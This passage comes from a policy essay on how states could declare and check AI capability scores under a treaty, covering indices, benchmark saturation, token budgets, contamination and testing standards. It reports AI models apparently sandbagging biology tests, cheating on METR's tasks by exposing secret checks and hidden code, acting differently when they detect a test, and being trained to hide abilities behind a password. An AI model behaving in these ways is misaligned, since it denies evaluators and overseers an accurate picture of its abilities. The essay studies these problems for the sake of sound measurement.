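The order is nearly the same in both columns. Models that score about 153 on the index complete no attacks, and a model scoring less than 5 points higher completes one in six. GPT-6 Astra fits the pattern. It led the index in September 2026 and was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level of the company's scale, as 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. But four models is a very small sample, and three different companies ran the tests.

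The general index contains almost nothing about cyber skill. Epoch AI acknowledges this in *Domain-specific ECI* and calculates a separate cyber index with 34 additional suites. On an earlier version of the cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch's table of general index values does not include Mythos Preview. A government that tracked only the general index would have missed that spring's largest jump in cyber skill.

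Epoch also cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its field. This matters more for security than any imprecision in the trend. For example, a military could train a model mainly on network attacks. If the model did badly at mathematics and general knowledge, the government could truthfully declare a low index value.

Biology tests provide a smaller warning. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the company's high-level biology tests, although it made small progress on the hardest ones. Its general ability had clearly improved. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, put it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on a separate index that Artificial Analysis maintains. Thezvi worried that the model might have recognised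 the biology tests and deliberately underperformed, so the lower scores may not reflect its real ability.

Good test results may also fail to carry over to practical work. The novices in the biology trial used models that did very well on biology benchmarks, but they still rarely finished. Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that neither of the top two models on the ECI met Epoch's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's own real tasks. These findings count against written dangerous-capability tests as much as against the index.

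The index is a reasonable guide to which general-purpose models need closer examination. It is a poor substitute for that examination, especially for specialised or secret systems. States could agree to rerun their dangerous-capability tests whenever their best model gained 5 index points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would mean new tests about every four months.

### How quickly tests wear out

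Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, saturated in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, or two or three problems out of 50, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to 李. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rounded figure of 98 percent.

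The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the second version in June, after a review that corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5 percent of the whole tier would have solved only about 9 percent of the rest.

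Cyber tests can become too easy even faster. In June 2026 Epoch counted ExploitBench, in which models attack known weaknesses in a web browser's software, among the new tests on which models still had room to improve. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on it.

Real differences in capability are hard to detect near the top of the scale. A rise from 95 to 99 percent on a suite with ARC-AGI's slope represents about 8 index points, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent pace. But on a set of 43 problems, that rise is fewer than two problems, which a model could gain or lose by luck.

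Faulty problems make high scores even harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real faults in published software, and automatic checks decide whether each repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the suite, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that repaired every fault properly might therefore score as low as 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a score above that level may partly reflect memory. Audits also found many faulty problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder suite of the same kind.

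Scores on tests of dangerous capability are also hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable score. Epoch rescaled its results on ExploitGym, another suite of software vulnerabilities, because the suite's creators estimated that models could fully exploit only 60 to 70 percent of them. A state that declared a score of 60 percent would look mediocre to a rival that did not know the maximum.

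### Naming a test in an agreement

If two governments had signed an agreement in July 2025 to declare their best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, by June 2026 they would have had to decide whether it covered the original problems or the corrected ones. By September, a state with a model as good as GPT-6 Astra would have declared about 98 percent, and a state with a much better model could have declared only slightly more. Ratification alone can take longer than a test stays useful, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's long delay suggests.

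Replacing the named test with an index would help only partly, because the maintainers of an index also replace test suites that are no longer useful. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points in early September, when it introduced a new version of its index. Its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* later showed 57 for the same model, presumably because the index had changed again. A rival state that compared declarations from the two dates would have mistaken the higher score for progress.

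The treaty text would be safer if it described the ability and left the suite to an annex. The international network of AI institutes, which includes AISI, similarly advises evaluators to define the objective before choosing a benchmark. A treaty might oblige each state to declare how far its best system gets, without human help, in an attack on a simulated company network. The annex would name a particular version of The Last Ones as the current way to measure this. It could also require a replacement suite once any declared score passed 80 percent, with a period in which both sides ran the old and new suites on the same models. Those shared results would link the two scales, as model B linked the easy and hard suites. If an audit then removed faulty tasks, each state could recompute its earlier declarations, provided it had kept the result for every task.

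Each replacement suite needs approval, which gives every party a way to obstruct. New START's telemetry exchange lapsed after Russia stopped attending the commission that had to renew it each year. An annex could keep the old suite in force until the parties agreed on a new one, but then a state could hide its progress by refusing to agree.

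## Why a score usually understates what a system can do

Once two governments have agreed on a task suite, each still has to decide what the other's score means. Evaluators usually treat a score as a lower bound on ability. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system solved a task in the test, it can solve that task under the conditions of the test.
2. If it failed, it might still solve the task under better conditions.
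3. So the share of tasks it solved is the least it can do on that suite, and its real ability may be higher.

For the model that repaired 31 of 50 faulty programs, each repair is direct evidence of ability, but a failure may have a cause other than inability, such as a crashed tool or a time limit that was too short. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first.

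The first premise also assumes that the system solved the task using the ability the testers wanted to measure. If it did not, the score can overstate that ability.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system showed in a test and what it could do with the best known methods. Nobody can measure it exactly, because someone may always find a better method. But researchers can vary one condition at a time and record how much the score changes.

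### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training. It compares gains on different benchmarks by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a maths test, or 55 percent with a calculator. If reaching 55 percent without the calculator would take five times the computing power in training, the calculator's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

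| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model a few solved examples | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Ask it to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tune it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
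| Have a verifier choose the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues took their results from other papers and ran no experiments. Those results often allowed only a minimum estimate of the gain, and the researchers had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, learning to use a calculator does not make a model better at everything. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their products, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much a current model has left to gain.

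The harness can still make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A rival that saw only the neutral harness result would have underrated the model by 37 percentage points on those puzzles.

### Token and time budgets

Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, because long runs cost money and, until late 2025, a larger allowance rarely changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular allowed many more tokens, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's case. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were unsolved with a cap of 10 million tokens but solved with a cap of 50 million.

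Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another doubling would bring the model to about 35 percent.

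This extra effort is cheap for a government. An attempt under the 50-million cap cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI has used a cyber suite of 71 tasks, and five attempts at each task would cost about $3,550 at the average price.

Budgets have an even larger effect on a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' 80 percent time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

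The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite used in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes experts 12 hours, so the suite cannot test a 14-hour horizon directly. AISI deliberately keeps the 2.5-million cap and a simple harness when it tracks progress over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A government that did the same could compare its scores from year to year, but it would know that each one was too low.

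AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so scores measured under a fixed token cap understate newer models more, and those are the models a rival government most wants to understand.

More tokens do not always help much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the token cap on SWE-bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, added the same amount. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack.

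Raising a model's token limit does not always raise its score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise in which one model ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking problems. Substantially raising the limit made almost no difference. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), other models' success on Cybench did rise with spending, though on a test of defending a network, runs that spent more did not reliably do better. A model that runs out of budget may therefore have been close to a solution or far from one, and testers can find out only by giving it a larger budget.

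### Attempts, feedback and safeguards

The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers, mostly from AISI, gave six models up to 999 submissions per attempt and compared the first submission with the best result. Performance rose on all five benchmarks in this part of the study, from a gain of 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects.

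On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9 points when the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and 25 when the testers told it whether each answer was correct. Whether the larger gain reflects real ability depends on the task. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so giving the model that feedback is realistic. Someone who needs the answer to a difficult research question can't tell the model whether it is right, because they don't know the answer themselves.

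Safeguards that remain active during a test can also lower the score, because a tester may count each refusal as a failure. They remained active when independent testers tried Claude Fable 5. Suppose a suite contains 50 attack tasks, and a model refuses 30 and solves 12 of the other 20. Its score is 24 percent, but it solved 60 percent of the tasks it attempted. If the refused tasks were no harder, 60 percent is a better estimate of what the model could do for a government that had removed the safeguards. Developers can give testers a version without safeguards. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied both the finished model and a "railfree" version to METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models.

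A model may also recognise that it is in a test and perform differently from how it would in ordinary use.

### What raises ability after the test

Even a perfectly thorough test describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. Its owner can later fine-tune it, write a better harness or connect it to other systems. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and some of the fine-tuning they studied cost less than 0.01 percent of that, or $5,000. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a wide range of people could pay for such work, and the state that declared the score might never hear of it.

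Improvements can also add to each other. In the same review, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific data raised its scores on maths benchmarks as much as using more than 67 times the training compute would have. Having the model also generate many answers and submit the most common one raised that figure to more than 2,000 times on two of the benchmarks. This second step needs no new training, only more computation per answer, so a government could apply it the day after declaring a score.

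A developer's own further work on a model can have the same effect. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish. The model's name had not changed, so if a state declared the first result under the name "Mythos Preview", its declaration would soon be out of date even though no new model had appeared.

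Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures take effect at a capability level below the dangerous one. A government reading a rival's declaration could similarly allow for more ability than the score shows. The right margin is hard to choose because the gap varies. In AISI's illustration, the larger token budget alone raises the score from 5 percent to 30, while on SWE-bench Pro, raising an already generous cap adds almost nothing.

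### Contamination and luck

Several things can push a score above real ability. One is contamination, where test problems or their answers appear in the model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer does solve the task, so the first premise of the lower-bound argument is literally true, but its success is weak evidence that it can solve new tasks of the same kind.

If a model has memorised a share *c* of the tasks and solves a share *p* of the rest, then

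score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that has memorised the repairs for 10 of 50 programs and can fix 52.5 percent of the other 40 would score 62 percent. AISI researchers warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems in their tests, just as leading models had trained on part of SWE-bench Verified. Secrecy reduces this risk, and AISI says this is one reason for the Canadian proposal to withhold sensitive test data.

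Luck matters most when testers can choose which result to report. Suppose a model can repair 62 percent of a large pool of programs, and testers give it ten different sets of 50 programs. The best of the ten results would be about 73 percent on average. With 500 programs in each set, it would be about 65 percent.

Scoring rules can produce a similar bias within a single test. The AISI researchers normally credited a model with its best answer on each task. When they gave no feedback and counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A doctor with ten answers from a model would not know which to follow, but a small pilot suggested that another AI model could often choose well among them.

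*CT0* (2026), a paper by the developers of a cybersecurity model, argues against comparing the best of several attempts with the result of a single attempt under a fixed budget. Both figures can be accurate. A model that solves a task once in ten tries has some ability to solve it, which may be all an attacker needs, but it may fail on the next try. A lower bound on what a system can sometimes do may therefore be far above what it does reliably.

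### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can distort a score much more than luck. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon. The method starts with the time that skilled humans take on each task. METR then fits a curve that describes how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t)))

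Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are chosen to fit the model's results. The horizon is the *t* at which the chance is 50 percent, which is where *a* = *b* × log *t*.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

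The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same runs of the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full working weeks. If cheating counts as success, the model passes so many of the longest tasks that the fitted curve barely declines over the range of the suite and reaches 50 percent only far beyond the longest task. If METR discards the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper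 end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

METR's usual rule treats an attempt that cheated as no evidence of ability, although the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The rule therefore tends to produce a lower bound, which makes 11.3 hours the most defensible figure to declare. Any cheating that METR missed would make that figure too high. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two honest testers could get different cheating rates from the same model.

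### Errors in the yardstick

Even if a model never cheated, its time horizon would not be a strict lower bound on what it can do, because the horizon comes from a curve that depends on how long tasks take humans as well as on whether the model solves them. METR reports that when it changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The models had not changed, so at least some of the old or new estimates were wrong, and the older ones for GPT-4 may have been too high.

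*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 11.3 hours could mean anything from about 5 to 26 hours. Including the humans who failed the tasks raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

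The units can also be misleading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A state could accurately declare a tenfold gain in either case, but its rival would need to know the starting point to judge how impressive the gain was.

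### Ability beyond the test

The lower-bound argument applies to tasks like those in the suite, but governments will want to draw conclusions about practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can complete. He cites data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. There, the work was messier than in tests, and models managed much shorter tasks. He says benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and many real tasks can't be marked that way.

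METR's results support the same conclusion. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings don't refute the lower-bound argument, since a model that completes a long coding task in a test can do that task. But that success doesn't show that it can run a research project. Low results in offices and laboratories may reflect poor harnesses or careless use, so Naam's evidence doesn't settle how capable the models would be with better elicitation.

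The international network of AI institutes distinguishes tests of best-case performance from tests of expected real-world use, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The same score can understate a system's best-case performance and overstate its performance in real-world use. A government worried about an attack would mostly want to know the best-case performance, because a hostile state has the money and staff to get close to it.

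### When "lower bound" holds

A declared score is a sound lower bound on a system's best performance, with an allowance for chance, when all of these are true:

- The model had not seen the problems or their answers in training.
- Somebody checked the successful attempts and counted any that relied on a forbidden shortcut as failures.
- The testers chose the scoring rule and the number of attempts in advance, and reported every run.
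- The claim covers only tasks like those in the suite, for a system with at least the budget and tools it had in the test.

Suppose inspectors check the 31 successful repairs and find that the model had memorised three and read the hidden checks in a fourth. They would count 27 successes out of 50, or 54 percent. The standard error is about 7 points, so they could say with roughly 95 percent confidence that the model can repair at least 42 percent of similar programs. The declared 62 percent was not a lower bound, even though all 31 programs passed their checks.

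If the inspectors had no access to the successful attempts, they could not make this correction. They would have to treat 62 percent as an estimate that might be wrong in either direction. A time horizon, even an honestly measured one, might also be wrong in either direction because of the errors in the human times.

A score near zero can satisfy every condition and still give almost no reassurance, because it is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard, for example by raising the token budget until the score stopped improving. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. Even a score that has stopped improving may reflect a poor harness, so two governments would need to agree on how much effort is enough before either could take reassurance from a low score.

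## Agreeing how hard the testers must try

An agreement on effort would fix each condition of a test. Some are simple to state, such as the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, which tools it had, how many attempts it got and how testers turned the attempts into a score. It would also have to specify how much work the testers do, including how many tokens and how much money they may spend on each task, whether they may fine-tune the model, how many hours experts may spend improving the harness, and when everyone may stop.

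According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of AI institutes, two companies can run the same version of a model with materially different abilities, for instance because one stores the parameters less precisely. The guide asks testers to record who ran the model and its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it works on a problem before answering.

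### What testers have already written down

METR (2024) published the most detailed procedure. Testers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best harness they have. They then run it on practice tasks, read the failures and sort them by cause. A crashed tool or a refusal is a "spurious" failure, which is easy to fix and reveals little about ability. Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure, with no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" are habits that are easy to correct on one task but useful on another, such as checking every step carefully, which can use up the model's tokens.

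Testers must repair or work around every spurious failure and do their best with the other failures. They may stop when they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. They then run the model on a separate set of test tasks, where they may still count a spurious failure as a success. If the debugging tool had crashed on four of the 50 faulty programs, METR's rule would let the testers report 35 successes instead of 31, although nobody knows whether the model would have repaired those four. The rule is reasonable in a safety test, where underrating a model is the worse mistake, but the result is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability.

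At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR recommends that another team later try to do so. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes a checklist for AISI's own staff, who are to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, and report both the techniques that helped and those that did not. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. This is a problem for a treaty because a technique that works well on one state's model may do little for the other's.

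The network's guide separates how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same if the aim is to compare models under identical conditions, but testers who want to know what a model can do should adapt them to that model.

It also recommends dividing the tasks into three sets, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts and harness, and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. Otherwise testers could tune the harness on the same tasks whose results they report. With this split, only about 12 of the 50 faulty programs would remain for the final test, and the standard error would rise from 7 percentage points to about 14. To keep 50 for the final test, the two governments would need about 200 programs.

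The guide leaves out agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, such as in a simulated cyberattack. In July 2026 AISI said the network would pay particular attention to these next. China does not belong to the network, so it would have to accept rules it had no part in writing or negotiate new ones.

### When the testers may stop

METR's example protocol, a companion to the guidelines, recommends allowing the model at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task (METR, 2024). At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert's 14 hours on The Last Ones would cost $1,400, so the model should get at least $2,800 per attempt, far more than AISI spent on its shorter cyber tasks.

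Governments could also agree to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than a set amount to the score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a similar check. A researcher worried that Claude Opus 4.5 had too few tokens and raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million. The model's time horizon barely changed, which suggested that the budget was not limiting its performance.

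The set amount has to be larger than the effect of luck. Suppose testers try 146 tuning programs five times each, or 730 attempts, at each budget. Luck in individual attempts gives the difference between two budgets' results a standard error of up to about 2.6 percentage points. If testing stopped when a doubling added less than 2 points, chance would often decide when it ended. A threshold of 5 points would be safer.

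The rule can also stop testers too early. Every model that has completed The Last Ones has needed at least 30 million tokens, so testers who raised the budget from 5 million tokens to 10 million and then 20 million would see no completions and might give up. They could avoid this by counting the steps the model completes and agreeing on a minimum budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* adds that a score may level off because of a time limit or a cap on actions, not because the model has reached its limit. The AISI researchers therefore recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, which would let a rival see whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

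### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Extra spending cannot make up for a harness that handicaps the model. For example, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that the model's developer designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense the record of a long game, called compaction.

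OpenAI had argued for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

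ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for six reasoning settings. Five of them appear here, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
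| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores came from different settings. With both at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points instead of 37. The effort setting barely changes the score with the Provider Adapter harness, but changes it by 45 points with the Standard harness. An agreement that fixed the Standard harness but not the reasoning effort would therefore let a state choose among widely different scores.

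A declaration should report the money spent on testing as well as the budget limit, because testers may exceed the limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a single run at $10,000, yet every published Astra run cost more.

If a state had built GPT-6 Astra, the score it should declare would depend on what a rival wanted to know. To learn what the system can do, the rival would need the 99.9 percent score, which the model achieved at lower cost and with features that OpenAI offers to its customers. To learn who is ahead, it would need the 62.7 percent score from the Standard harness, together with its own model's score on that harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily people confuse these uses. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, a gap of 92 points, when the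 gap on the same harness was 55.

The state should declare both scores and label them. If the form has room for only one, it should be the higher, because a government that declared 62.7 percent while knowing about the other result would mislead its rival with an accurate number. The higher score also has a weakness, which is that it saturates the test.

### Fixed effort

A fixed-effort standard gives every model the same harness, budget and number of attempts. Each side can repeat the test on any model it has access to, and scores from different years are comparable. However, the standard understates the capabilities of the newest models most, as the experiments with token caps showed.

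Testing rivals in the same harness may not compare them fairly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks, such as finding information online and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher in one harness than in another, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only about 6. If two states had adopted the simplest of the three harnesses, the state with the Opus-like model would have looked weaker than it was. The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 if those count as failures. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

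Other evidence is more favorable to common harnesses. Starace cites an evaluation of 33 harnesses in which absolute scores became harder to predict when the harness changed, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. METR found no significant difference between its general-purpose harnesses and the ones Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, at least for the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A fixed standard is therefore a reasonable way to rank models and track progress, as long as nobody treats its scores as upper limits on what the models can do.

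### Best effort

Under a best-effort standard, each state tries whatever it likes and declares the highest valid score it gets. That score is closer to what a worried rival wants to know, but the rival cannot check how hard the testers tried. Outside testers have the same difficulty even when a developer cooperates. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

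A best-effort claim can be disproved, however, even though it can't be proved. One question in METR's example protocol is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. Two governments could check this by giving a second team the same model and a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to beat the declared score. If the team raised it from 62 to 80 percent, the first testers had not tried hard enough or had not disclosed that their effort was limited. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the claim was true, since the second team might be less skilled.

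The governments could also measure the testers' skill by having them try to uncover abilities deliberately hidden in a practice model before they test the real one. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide certain abilities unless given a password, then tested which elicitation techniques could reveal those abilities. Such a test would expose incompetent testers, but a team could still work hard on the practice model and then hold back on its own state's model.

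### Fixed effort plus a safety margin

A third option is to run a fixed test and add a margin for what better methods might achieve. This takes little effort, and nobody has to reveal the better methods. METR adds a similar margin for the passage of time when it projects a model's time horizon forward, as it did over six months in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment.

The size of the margin is hard to choose, because a margin based on the last model can be too small for the next one. Suppose two governments had set a margin for ARC-AGI-3 in August 2026. Better settings had just added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so they might have agreed on 25 points. In September they would have added those points to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent and concluded that the model could reach about 88 percent. It had already reached 98.6 percent at the same effort setting. The comparison is approximate, because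 the Sol scores come from the public puzzles and the Astra scores from a set that ARC Prize does not publish. Near the top of the scale, a margin in percentage points can also give a total above 100.

The receiving government can add its own margin without the declaring government's permission, and will probably trust that margin more than a negotiated one. To choose it well, the receiving government needs past cases where it can see both the fixed score and the best score for the same model, which is another reason to declare both. The two governments then don't need to negotiate a margin unless a treaty sets a threshold that scores must not cross.

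### A sample declaration

The form below combines the fixed and best-effort standards. The country, the model and the results are invented.

| Field | Common conditions | Best effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model K, version of 1 March, on the developer's own computers | Same |
| Task suite | Program Repair 2.0: 4 programs for exploration, 146 for tuning, 50 for the final test | Same |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
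| Harness and tools | Agreed harness 1.0; command line only | Developer's harness; command line, debugger and code search |
| Reasoning effort | High | Maximum |
| Token limit per attempt | 10 million | 50 million |
| Average cost per attempt | $3 | $11 |
| Attempts per program | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning | None | On the tuning programs only |
| Expert time | None | 240 hours |
| Scoring rule | Share of attempts that pass the hidden checks; forbidden shortcuts count as failures | Same |
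| Stopping rule | Fixed budget | Stop after two doublings in a row add less than 5 points each; the last two added 3 and 1 |
| Score | 155 of 250 attempts (62%) | 195 of 250 attempts (78%) |
| Likely range on similar programs | 49 to 75% | 67 to 89% |
| Testers' statement | Not required | "We know of no easy way to raise this score dramatically." |

A state could hand over every field of its declaration except the results before the test began. This would make it harder to change the rules after seeing a disappointing or embarrassing score. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. Two of them work at the European Commission's AI Office.

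The last objection is that if a state explains in the right-hand column how it got from 62 to 78 percent, its rival may be able to improve its own models in the same way. But the form reveals only how much work the testers did and roughly what kind. It shows that they spent 240 hours and added a debugger, but not the prompts themselves or how the harness worked. Some methods are also already public, including the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

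ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends matching disclosure to the audience. Developers can receive detailed findings, trusted governments can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the results but not enough to help anyone misuse the model. A rival government fits none of these groups well. It needs more than the public does to judge a declaration, but the declaring state trusts it less than almost anyone. For software repair, the form above may be a fair compromise. For network attacks, even naming the most useful tool could help the rival, so a state might declare the hours and money spent but not the tools, which would make it harder for the rival to judge whether the effort had been serious.

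## Comparing scores across languages, test suites and national testing regimes

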